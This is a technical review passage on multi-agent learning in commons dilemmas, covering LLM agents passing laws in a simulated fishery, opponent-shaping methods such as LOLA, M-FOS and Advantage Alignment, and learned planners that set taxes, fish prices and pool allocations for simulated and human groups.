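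In the experiments above, the researchers decided what agents could pay for or punish. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the harvesters decide. Rehm's environment, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends GovSim, a simulated fishery for language-model agents. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and the fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units per round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

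After fishing in each round, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws written as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, set the share of any excess that an offender forfeits, move resources between accounts and a common treasury, or expel members. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters a summary of the proposal along with its immediate effects. Laws that win a majority stay in force in later rounds. The simulator enforces them, so no agent loses anything by punishing another.

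Rehm ran eight models from four providers five times each, giving 40 runs per condition. The comparison groups could talk but could not make laws. A community counted as intact if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled members.

| Fishery | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
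| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, or nine runs out of 40. The evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone but 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The gain also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine runs, going from no intact communities to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

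The study does not isolate the effect of penalties. In the abundant fishery, the agents passed 160 laws with catch limits and 57 welfare laws that shared out resources. The group exceeded the sustainable catch in about a fifth of rounds both with and without laws, so part of the gain may have come from sharing rather than restraint.

Under fatal scarcity, the gain almost disappeared. Once capacity has fallen to 56, an equal division of the sustainable catch gives each agent 5.6 units, less than the 7 it needs. A penalty for overfishing can protect the stock, but the sustainable catch still feeds only four of the five agents, so the group has to lose a member or draw on resources from elsewhere. When Rehm started the treasury with 100 units, 11 of 40 communities survived intact, ten of them with all five members. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also produced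 11 intact communities, but all of them had expelled at least one member.

Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. In the standard runs under fatal scarcity, 118 proposals had previews that named the members to be removed, and 2 of these proposals won a majority. In a separate experiment, Rehm put versions of one expulsion law to the vote. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would take effect only in a later round and the preview named nobody.

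## Shaping how other agents learn

A harvester can change what its neighbours learn without paying or fining them. How much it harvests affects the rewards they get from harvesting, and neighbours that learn by trial and error adjust their behaviour in response. Learning-aware methods account for this when choosing an agent's actions. They have produced reciprocity between self-interested learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a commons, the same reasoning can lead an agent to harvest more, because its rivals then learn to harvest less.

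### One learning step ahead

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if the other agents' policies were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, in which an agent instead evaluates its return after the other agent's next learning step.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns, which depend on both sets of parameters. Agent 2 is a naive learner, meaning that it follows the gradient of its own return. Its next step is

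Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is the size of the step. Agent 1 tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which for a small step is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

What pays for agent 2 depends on what agent 1 does, so agent 1 has some control over Δθ₂. It therefore moves its own parameters in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 affects agent 2's learning step. LIO's incentive functions rely on the same two effects but act through rewards given to other agents.

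### A shaper that over-harvests

A two-player version of the token game, without the limit of 25 tokens, shows what this second term does in a commons. Each player still earns xᵢ(18 − 0.25X). At the equilibrium of 24 tokens each, both players earn 144, but they would each earn 162 at the group's optimum of 18 tokens each.

Suppose player 2 always settles on its best reply, which is 36 minus half of player 1's tokens. If player 1 takes this into account, its payoff becomes x₁(9 − 0.125x₁), which is highest at 36 tokens. Player 2 then puts in 18. Player 1 earns 162, as much as it would at the group's optimum, and player 2 earns only 81. The total in the commons rises from 48 tokens to 54.

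LOLA leads to the same outcome. Each extra token from player 2 lowers player 1's payoff by 0.25x₁, a quarter of player 1's own tokens, and each extra token from player 1 lowers player 2's gradient by 0.25. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive, and the second term of the LOLA update, 0.0625ηx₁, always pushes player 1 to put in more. With η = 2, player 2 reaches its best reply in a single step, and LOLA settles at exactly 36 tokens for player 1 and 18 for player 2.

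If both players use LOLA with η = 2, each tries to crowd out the other. They settle at 28.8 tokens each and earn about 104, compared with 144 for two naive learners. Something similar happens in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver gains a little by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA usually went straight to make the other driver swerve. This earned 0.94 against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other lost about 86 each.

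### Conduct that depends on the past

In these calculations, a player can choose only a single number of tokens, which stays the same whether or not the other player holds back, so the player cannot reward the other for restraint. The result changes if the game is repeated and the shaper can respond to the learner's earlier choices.

Suppose the shaper copies the number of tokens the learner put in last time, and the learner tries each number long enough to see its average return. A learner that puts in x tokens then faces x tokens from the shaper and earns x(18 − 0.5x). This is highest at x = 18, which is the group's optimum.

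The shaper can also use its position to take a larger share. If it puts in twice as many tokens as the learner did, the learner earns x(18 − 0.75x) from x tokens and does best with 12, so the shaper puts in 24. Whatever multiple the shaper uses, the learner's best choice brings the total to 36, so the commons always yields its maximum and the multiple affects only how the players divide it.

| Players | Tokens | Payoffs |
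|---|---|---|
| Group's optimum | 18 and 18 | 162 and 162 |
| Two naive learners | 24 and 24 | 144 and 144 |
| Shaper with one fixed number, and a learner | 36 and 18 | 162 and 81 |
| Two LOLA players with one number each (η = 2) | 28.8 and 28.8 | 104 and 104 |
| Shaper that copies, and a learner | 18 and 18 | 162 and 162 |
| Shaper that doubles, and a learner | 24 and 12 | 216 and 108 |

In this commons, shaping favours restraint only when agents' behaviour can depend on past conduct, and even then it does not ensure a fair division. The doubling rule resembles the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner fixes a linear relation between the two players' payoffs that favours itself, yet the other player still does best by cooperating.

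Foerster and colleagues gave their agents this kind of memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81 per cent of them played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, their average fell to −1.17.

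LOLA also did better than a naive learner when the two were paired, earning −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54. Two naive learners paired together earned −1.99 in that comparison, so the naive learner also benefited from being paired with a shaper.

### What LOLA has to know

LOLA requires the other agent's parameters and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the parameters in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the figure was about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random picking.

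The second derivatives are also hard to estimate from samples, and the noise can make learning unstable. LOLA models only one learning step ahead, so it cannot plan a long series of rewards and punishments.

Another problem is that when two shapers meet, each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogant, since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. It also notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay. The token game has such a point at 24 tokens each, where the ordinary gradient is zero but LOLA's second term is 1.5η, so both players add tokens.

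### The other agent's learning as a game

Lu and colleagues avoided the derivatives by treating the other agent's whole course of learning as a game to be learned. In their method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), an entire episode of the original game counts as one move in a larger game:

1. The shaper observes the policies that both agents used in the last episode or, in complex games, a record of how they played.
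2. It chooses its own policy for the next episode.
3. The agents play the episode, and the shaper's return counts as its reward for that move.
4. The other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule.

The shaper learns by trial and error to maximise its total return over many episodes (100 in the matrix games). It doesn't need access to the other agent's learning rule or rewards, and it can accept early losses if they lead to higher returns later.

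M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 and the naive learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and outright defection. The learner, which updated in small steps, never caught up. Against a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute the best reply to it, M-FOS found a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71. It also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

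Two M-FOS agents trained together averaged −1.01, close to full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. To make this outcome more likely, Lu and colleagues first trained the agents only against naive learners and then paired them with each other more and more often, because independent learning in the larger game is unstable and depends heavily on the starting policies. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes exploitation as the common result of training M-FOS against naive learners, and reciprocity as the result of training shapers against each other.

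M-FOS uses one network to play and another to steer it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Shaper, which combines the two into a single recurrent network. A shaping agent needs to remember what the other agent did earlier in the episode, so that it can reward or punish that agent, and how the other agent's policy has changed between episodes. Shaper stores both in the network's memory, which it clears only after a whole series of episodes.

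The benefit to the other agent varied between games. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned about 22.4 per episode and the naive learner 21.5, while agents in the comparison groups without shaping earned 5.6 to 7.0. In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.6 and the learner lost 3.4. A simpler shaper without memory earned 5.4 in the same game, and the learner lost 4.2. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is a poor test because simple strategies can shape the other agent, which also weakens the evidence from earlier experiments with it.

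### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced opponent shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule and applied it to a harvesting game. The method uses each action's advantage, which is the return an agent expects after taking that action minus the return it expects from its usual behaviour in the same situation.

Duque and colleagues assume that each of the other agents learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from the action. An agent can therefore make another agent's action more likely by raising the other agent's return from it. It has an incentive to do this for actions that turned out well for itself, and can do so by treating the other agent well afterwards.

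In the two-agent version, agent 1 replaces its ordinary advantage at step t with

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The bracket measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, with older steps counting for less. A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage at the current step. In practice β sets the weight of the shaping term. Depending on the signs of the two factors, that term has one of four effects, which Duque and colleagues give names to:

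| How things have gone for the agent | Current advantage of the other agent | Effect on the agent's current action | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Well | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Badly | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Badly | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

Suppose picking the last apple in a patch has an advantage of 0.5 for an agent and −0.4 for its neighbour. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and a past total of 2, the modified advantage is 0.5 − 0.79 = −0.29, so the agent learns to leave the apple. If β is 0.5 instead, the modified advantage is 0.10, and the agent learns to take it. If the past total is −2 and β = 1, the modified advantage rises to 1.29, and the agent learns faster than a selfish agent would to take the apple.

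The shaping term is a weight on the other agent's interests that changes with experience and can become negative. With a fixed weight, such as the one in prosocial rewards, an agent stays just as considerate towards a partner that harms it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, it cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit it.

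Duque and colleagues also prove that the method preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, every action an agent uses gives it the same expected return, so all the advantages are zero, the shaping term vanishes, and the agents have no reason to leave. In the two-player token game with one number per player, this implies that both would stay at 24, whereas LOLA would push them higher. But preserving equilibria does not help them get down to 18. Like potential-based shaping, Advantage Alignment can affect which equilibrium learners reach, and this matters only in games where restraint is one of several equilibria.

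### Guarded bushes in Commons Harvest

The main evidence on learning-aware shaping in a shared harvest comes from Commons Harvest Open, the Melting Pot version of the apple game. Seven agents share six bushes. Each agent sees only the pixels of its surroundings and can zap the others.

With several agents, the last factor of Duque and colleagues' formula is the sum of all the other agents' advantages. The bracket still holds the sum of the agent's own past advantages, no matter who caused them. An agent harmed by one greedy neighbour therefore becomes less considerate towards all six neighbours.

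During training, five copies of the current policy played with two earlier versions of it. In the tests, five copies of the trained policy shared the orchard with two exploiters. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an exploiter trained for a billion steps gets 1. Duque and colleagues trained with ten random seeds, selected the best agent and evaluated it 100 times, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest.

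The researchers compared Advantage Alignment with Melting Pot's own baselines, some of them prosocial, and with two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that they trained themselves. Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 in one test scenario and 1.48 in the other, an average of 1.63. PPO agents trained on their own rewards averaged 0.94, which no other baseline exceeded, and PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards averaged 0.39. In recorded episodes, the Advantage Alignment agents also kept more bushes alive for longer than either PPO group.

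This is a large improvement, but much of it came from keeping others out. Duque and colleagues describe what the best agent learned for each of three values of β:

- With β = 0.5, agents picked apples as fast as they could.
- With β = 1, each agent guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and picked its apples with moderate restraint. This policy produced the score of 1.63.
- With β = 2, agents moved along fixed routes and ate only some of the apples on each bush. This policy had the highest return for the group as a whole, but greedy agents exploited it and it did poorly in the tests.

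The winning policy resembles the only agent with a beam in the original Harvest game, which conserved its patch because it could drive the others away. Disabling zapping would show how much restraint remained. The strongest shaping term produced the most restrained policy, which suggests that the method can teach agents to leave apples unpicked when all of them use it.

The scoring also favours guarding because it counts only the five copies' harvest, so a policy can score higher by shutting the exploiters out even if the whole group collects no more. Selecting the best of ten seeds shows what the method can achieve but is a poor guide to what a single training run would produce.

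### More learners and more shapers

A shaper's influence becomes weaker as the group grows. In the token game with eight players and the usual limit of 25 tokens, suppose one player is a shaper and the other seven settle on their best replies. If the shaper can only choose a single number of tokens, it does best by choosing all 25. It then earns 36.7 instead of 16, each of the others earns 8.6, and the group's total falls from 128 to 97.

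Reciprocity is also weaker with seven learners. If the shaper copies their average, it adds only a seventh of a token for each extra token one player puts in. The learners then settle at 7.9 tokens each instead of 8, whereas copying brought a single learner down from 24 to 18. To hold all seven at 4.5, the shaper would have to add seven tokens for every extra token from any one of them. With 25 tokens, it could do this for about three extra tokens, and each time it would also punish the six players who had held back.

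In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested LOLA and Shaper with three to five players in several repeated games, including one they call the Tragedy of the Commons. In that game, each player either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 3, or defects. If enough players cooperate, everyone's payoff rises by 5. The threshold is two cooperators with three players, and three cooperators with four or five.

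Despite its name, this game differs from a shared harvest because nobody has to give up a harvest that would still benefit them. When exactly the required number cooperate, each cooperator earns 2 and would earn nothing by defecting, because the benefit would disappear. Each defector earns 5 and would earn only 2 by cooperating. Cooperation at the threshold is therefore an equilibrium, and with four or five players the difficulty is getting three to cooperate at the same time.

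When one agent used a shaping method and the rest were naive learners, Shaper improved the group's welfare more than LOLA did in most of the games. It also exploited its co-players in every three-player game. Both methods lost their advantage over naive learning as the number of players increased, and Shaper had particular trouble in the commons game and in a stag hunt that required a minimum number of cooperators.

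The four-player commons game was harder than the five-player one. If everyone chooses at random, at least three of four players cooperate 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for at least three of five. Learners in the smaller group are therefore less likely to discover by chance that cooperation is rewarded.

Adding more shapers did not solve the problem. In the three-player commons game, two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Shapers failed to coordinate when there were more players or more shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the population were shapers, and it fell once they formed a majority and exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. More shapers consistently helped only in the snowdrift game, where one player clearing the road is enough for everyone. These results come from five random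 seeds.

### Mutual extortion as a route to cooperation

Agents may learn to cooperate by first learning to exploit each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on an explanation from Meulemans and colleagues (2025), whose learning-aware policy gradients reward an agent for its returns over several of the other agent's learning steps. According to this explanation, the best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, but when two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating. A population that contains both naive learners and shapers puts agents under pressure both to extort and to cooperate.

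Weis and colleagues argue that separate naive learners are unnecessary if the agents can adapt within an episode. They trained sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of an episode, on repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies drawn at random. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out from play.

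Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. If they trained only against another learner, or if they received information identifying the opponent, they ended up defecting against each other. These results held across ten random seeds and for both an ordinary learning method and one that plans with a learned model.

Further experiments tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to find its best response within an episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative.

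All of this evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can only cooperate or defect. In a commons, harvesters choose amounts, and demands can escalate. If two players both follow the doubling rule, each puts in twice as many tokens as the other did last time, and within a few rounds the commons yields less than the outside option. Learners might abandon the rule before then, but experiments with two actions cannot show whether they would settle at the group's optimum.

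### Language models and climate investment

Language models can also shape one another's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted Shaper to a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. The method, ShapeLLM, puts the shaper's memory into its prompt as the last pair of moves and a count of each outcome so far. The other model updates its parameters after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes.

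Two models that trained without shaping ended in mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one model shaped the other, it led the other into outcomes the shaper could exploit, in that game and in Matching Pennies and Chicken. In a stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved coordination and the joint payoff. As with the smaller networks, whether the other player benefited depended on the structure of the game. All these games had two players and two actions, and none had a resource that could run out.

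*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over 100 years. By default, five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on mitigation, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Mitigation lowers the risk of extreme heat, heavy rain and drought for everyone, so this is a public-goods problem, closer to cleaning the river in Cleanup than to leaving apples on a tree.

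InvestESG was barely a dilemma at its default settings. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues measured this with the price of anarchy, the best possible total return divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It was close to 1 in InvestESG, compared with about 2.5 in the eight-player token game. Making investors care almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social scores left the outcome nearly unchanged. In a test with one company and one investor, mitigation rose sharply only when each dollar spent on it had about 30 times its default effect. Below that level, mitigation was unprofitable even for a company that received all the benefit.

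The main experiments multiplied the effect of mitigation by 70, which did create a dilemma. Advantage Alignment then produced the highest total wealth of the methods in the training curves, ahead of PPO agents with various levels of environmental incentive. It reached the same final climate risk with much less spending on mitigation, apparently because the companies timed and placed their spending better.

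## Prices, taxes and allocations set by a planner

In a group of eight harvesters, one that tries to steer the others through its own behavior has little influence on any of them. A planner can change the payoffs of all eight at once by taxing each unit taken, setting the price at which harvesters sell, or deciding how much each one receives.

### A tax equal to the damage

At the optimum of the token game, each player puts in 4.5 tokens, so any player's seven rivals hold 31.5 between them. One more token lowers the return on each of those by 0.25 cents and costs the rivals 0.25 × 31.5 = 7.875 cents in total. Suppose a planner charges every player that amount per token. A player then stops adding tokens when

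18 − 7.875 − 0.25X − 0.25xᵢ = 0.

With eight equal players, X = 8xᵢ and the condition becomes 10.125 = 2.25xᵢ, so each puts in 4.5 tokens. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tax equal to the damage that a production decision does to others.

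The flat rate also determines how the players divide the harvest, which a shared group reward does not. Under the tax, a player with more tokens than the others loses more of its own return by adding another, so equal shares are the only equilibrium.

The tax raises 283.5 cents and leaves each player with about 5 cents, compared with 16 before the tax. The players benefit only if they get the money back, as they do under a contract that charges the same rate and divides each player's payment among the other seven. If the planner splits the revenue equally among all eight players, each recovers an eighth of its own tax, so the planner has to charge 9 cents per token to limit harvesting as much.

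To calculate the tax rate, the planner needed the formula for the return from the commons, the outside return and the number of players. To collect the tax, it had to count each player's tokens. It did not need to know how the players learn. For a living stock, it would also need the growth rule, and a rate that suits one stock can be wrong for another. Danassis and colleagues note that putting a monetary value on such damage can be quite impractical, and that attempts to calculate and enforce an optimal annual catch have often failed to prevent overfishing.

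### Finding the rate by trial

A planner that learns can replace the calculation with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the harvesters adapt to the current tax. In the outer loop, the planner looks at the result and adjusts the tax. If x*(τ) is the harvest that players settle on under a tax of τ, and W is the planner's objective, the planner searches for the τ that maximises

W(τ, x*(τ)).

In the token game, a planner that wants the largest total return, including the tax revenue, would see the following.

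| Tax per token (cents) | Tokens per player after they settle | Group's net return (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 277 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 324 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 270 |

These four trials would point the planner towards 8 cents even if it didn't know the formula. The planner still has to measure the group's return, and it has to wait for the players to respond to each tax before measuring. If it raised the tax from 0 to 8 cents and measured before the players had cut back, it would find the same 128 cents and might conclude that the tax had no effect.

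### Learned prices in a fishery

Danassis and colleagues trained a planner to set fish prices. Eight harvesters fish four stocks and sell to eight buyers. The stocks follow the growth rule given at the start of this report. Each harvester chooses how much effort to put into each stock, knowing only the previous prices and its own previous efforts and revenue. New buyers with random budgets and tastes arrive at every step.

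Market equilibrium prices, the baseline for comparison, are those at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish sell. These prices do little to discourage depletion. If the catch of a single stock halves while budgets stay the same, the price doubles and the harvesters' total revenue does not change. As a group, they lose no income until there are no fish left to sell, and each can still gain by taking a larger share of the catch.

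The planner observes the harvesters' efforts, the stock levels, and the buyers' budgets and valuations, and sets a price for each kind of fish. Its reward is a weighted sum of the harvesters' average revenue, the buyers' average benefit, a fairness index, and a penalty for how far the most depleted stock has fallen below its unfished level. The planner and the harvesters learn at the same time.

Fishing costs nothing in this model, so multiplying all prices by the same number would not change a harvester's best plan. The planner can influence harvesting only by varying prices over time, for example by paying little while a stock is low.

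The table shows changes from the market equilibrium, averaged over eight training runs. A negative number in the last column means a healthier stock.

| Planner's objective | Harvesters' revenue | Buyers' benefit | Shortfall of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | −7.4% | −7.0% | −15.3% |
| Harvesters only | −1.7% | −24.7% | −2.6% |
| Buyers only | −72.9% | +15.4% | −10.6% |
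| Stock only | −31.4% | +1.2% | −21.8% |
| Fairness only | −34.1% | +2.9% | −13.0% |

In this setting, the stock averaged 34 per cent below its unfished level under market prices, 28.5 per cent under the equally weighted planner and 26 per cent under the planner that optimised only for the stock. None of these levels is alarming, because under this growth rule the largest steady catch comes from a stock that starts each period about 24 per cent below its unfished level.

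The planner made much more difference when Danassis and colleagues reduced the unfished stocks by nearly half. The average shortfall was 97.3 per cent under market prices, 82.1 per cent under the equally weighted planner and 63.3 per cent under the stock-only planner. A stock held at those levels would yield about 5, 33 and 63 per cent of its largest steady catch. Harvesters wiped out the resources in 9.8 per cent of episodes under market prices, compared with 4.6 per cent under the equally weighted planner and 2.2 per cent under the stock-only planner.

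Danassis and colleagues also argue that market prices can lead to depletion even when a single harvester controls the whole catch and plans optimally. Their proof requires an extreme collapse in demand. In their 60-month example, the buyers' total budget in the first month must be at least 47.5 times that of any later month, the second month's must be nearly 47 times that of any month after it, and so on. An extended version of the paper adds numerical solutions in which the best effort is strictly between zero and the maximum, which suggests that a sole harvester would usually hold back. The case for intervening in this fishery therefore depends on the simulations with competing harvesters.

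### Dividing a pool among people

The best evidence that a learned planner can work with people comes from a different kind of game. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave groups of four people a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among the players, and each player chooses how much to keep and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool, which cannot exceed 200 units and cannot recover once it is empty. If the planner distributes all of a full pool and everyone returns five sevenths of what they receive, the pool refills completely and the group can keep about 57 units every round.

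Suppose four players each receive 50 units and return 50, 40, 10 and 0. The pool then holds 140. An equal rule gives each player 35 in the next round, and a proportional rule gives them 70, 56, 14 and 0.

Under the equal rule, a player who returns one unit gets back only 0.35 units in the next round, because the others receive three quarters of the proceeds. Under the proportional rule, the player gets back 1.4 units as long as the pool is below its limit, whatever the others do. The pool then works like four private savings accounts. But a player who returns nothing even once receives nothing in the next round, and so can never return anything again.

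Koster and colleagues could not train a planner on live participants because training needed far too many games. Instead, they recorded 537 games between people under various rules and early planners, and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the planner on these virtual players to maximise the total that a group kept over 40 rounds. The virtual players did not learn further during this stage, but they had a memory and could respond to how the planner had treated them earlier in a game. After training, the researchers used the planner with new human groups.

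In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. They did not know how many rounds there would be. The mixed rule gave equal weight to the equal and proportional rules. The Gini coefficients measure inequality in what the players kept.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Of those, games with all four players still active | Gini coefficient |
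|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that groups under the learned planner kept about 150 per cent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three alternatives. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those pools collapsed and nobody kept much.

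The learned planner's advantage over the proportional and mixed rules was that it avoided the main failure of each. It did not sustain the pool significantly longer than the proportional rule, or keep significantly more players active than the mixed rule. The proportional rule, however, often preserved the pool by leaving it to a single player, much as the lone agent with a beam in Harvest preserved its own patch.

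### Brief exclusion and a simpler rule

The learned planner punished low contributors briefly, typically giving them nothing for one to five rounds and then making a more generous offer, which gave them something to return. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled. Koster and colleagues confirmed this effect of the pool level by feeding the planner false levels in games with the virtual players.

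They then wrote a rule simple enough to explain to participants. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, and the weight on the equal share depends on the size of the pool, R:

w = (R/200)²²

The exponent was chosen by searching for the value that earned the virtual players the most. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round receives almost nothing when the pool holds 140 units, about 4 when it holds 180, about 15 when it holds 190, and 50 when it is full. Players readmitted before the pool is nearly full would get too little to take a proper part in the game again.

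In a second experiment, with 40 new groups per rule, players earned more under both the simple rule and the learned planner than under the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the planner, but they were more equal under the simple rule. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on data from 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned somewhat more under the new planner, but their earnings were again less equal.

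The players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. This difference may come partly from the instructions, which described how the simple rule worked but gave only the learned planner's goal.

A fourth experiment tested whether the benefit would last as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row under either the new planner or the proportional rule. Players under the proportional rule also read in their instructions that keeping 29 per cent of each offer would sustain the pool. Groups with the planner earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell.

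### Returning units and leaving them alone

These players cannot harvest freely, because they only decide how much to return from an amount that the planner has already chosen. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the classic commons problem, and suggest thinking of the planner as setting quotas on extraction. But a planner that can give someone nothing has already solved the problem of exclusion, and fisheries are hard to manage because a fisher who receives no quota may still go fishing.

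The resource also grows differently from a fish stock. Fish breed when people leave them in the water, but units in these experiments grow only if the planner gives them to players and the players return them. The experiments are therefore good evidence about getting people to contribute, and about brief exclusion as a penalty where exclusion is possible, but weaker evidence about getting people to take less.

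### Pools on a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea from one pool to many overlapping ones. In the simulation, each of 50 individuals has a pool shared with their neighbours, four on average. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and to each neighbour's. The contributions grow by half, up to a limit, and the planner divides each pool among its members.

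Individuals here learn by imitation rather than from their own rewards. Each compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and is more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour did better. Everyone also consumes resources at every step, and an individual with too little left cannot cooperate, whatever its strategy.

Equal division reduced cooperation and resources to almost zero. Proportional division kept cooperation at about 0.5 but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected members, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 1 over 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, although its reward depended only on average resources.

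The planner needed its designers' knowledge of a good rule to learn this policy. Without guidance, none of eight training runs succeeded, and average cooperation was 0.05. Imitating the equal and proportional rules early in training raised cooperation to 0.61, but still no run succeeded. When Oin and colleagues added a rule that moves between the two depending on the pool, based on the one from the human experiments, seven of eight runs succeeded.

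The learned planner was also less reliable on new networks and over 20,000 steps. On two of the four network types, cooperation rose and then declined. A simpler rule extracted from the planner was more reliable on all four. It combines proportional division, equal division and leaving resources with the central individual, weighting each according to the local group's wealth and the central individual's number of neighbours. The rule sometimes lets poorly connected individuals keep more of their own pool, and it divides rich pools around highly connected individuals more equally. A version that ignored the number of neighbours worked well only where everyone had the same number.

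Scarcity has opposite effects in the two studies. The rule for human groups is strictest when the pool is low. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, equal division has its largest weight, about 40 per cent, in the poorest local groups. A likely reason is that individuals in the network game can no longer cooperate when their resources run low, so withholding support from them removes future contributors.

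### Authority, data and whose welfare counts

All these planners need the authority to enforce their decisions. If one player in the token game evades the tax of 7.875 cents, it puts in all 25 of its tokens, and the seven who pay cut back to about 1.9 each. The total is 38.6 tokens, close to the optimum of 36, but the evader takes 209 of the group's 322 cents. Weak enforcement can therefore leave the resource in good condition while making the division of earnings much less fair.

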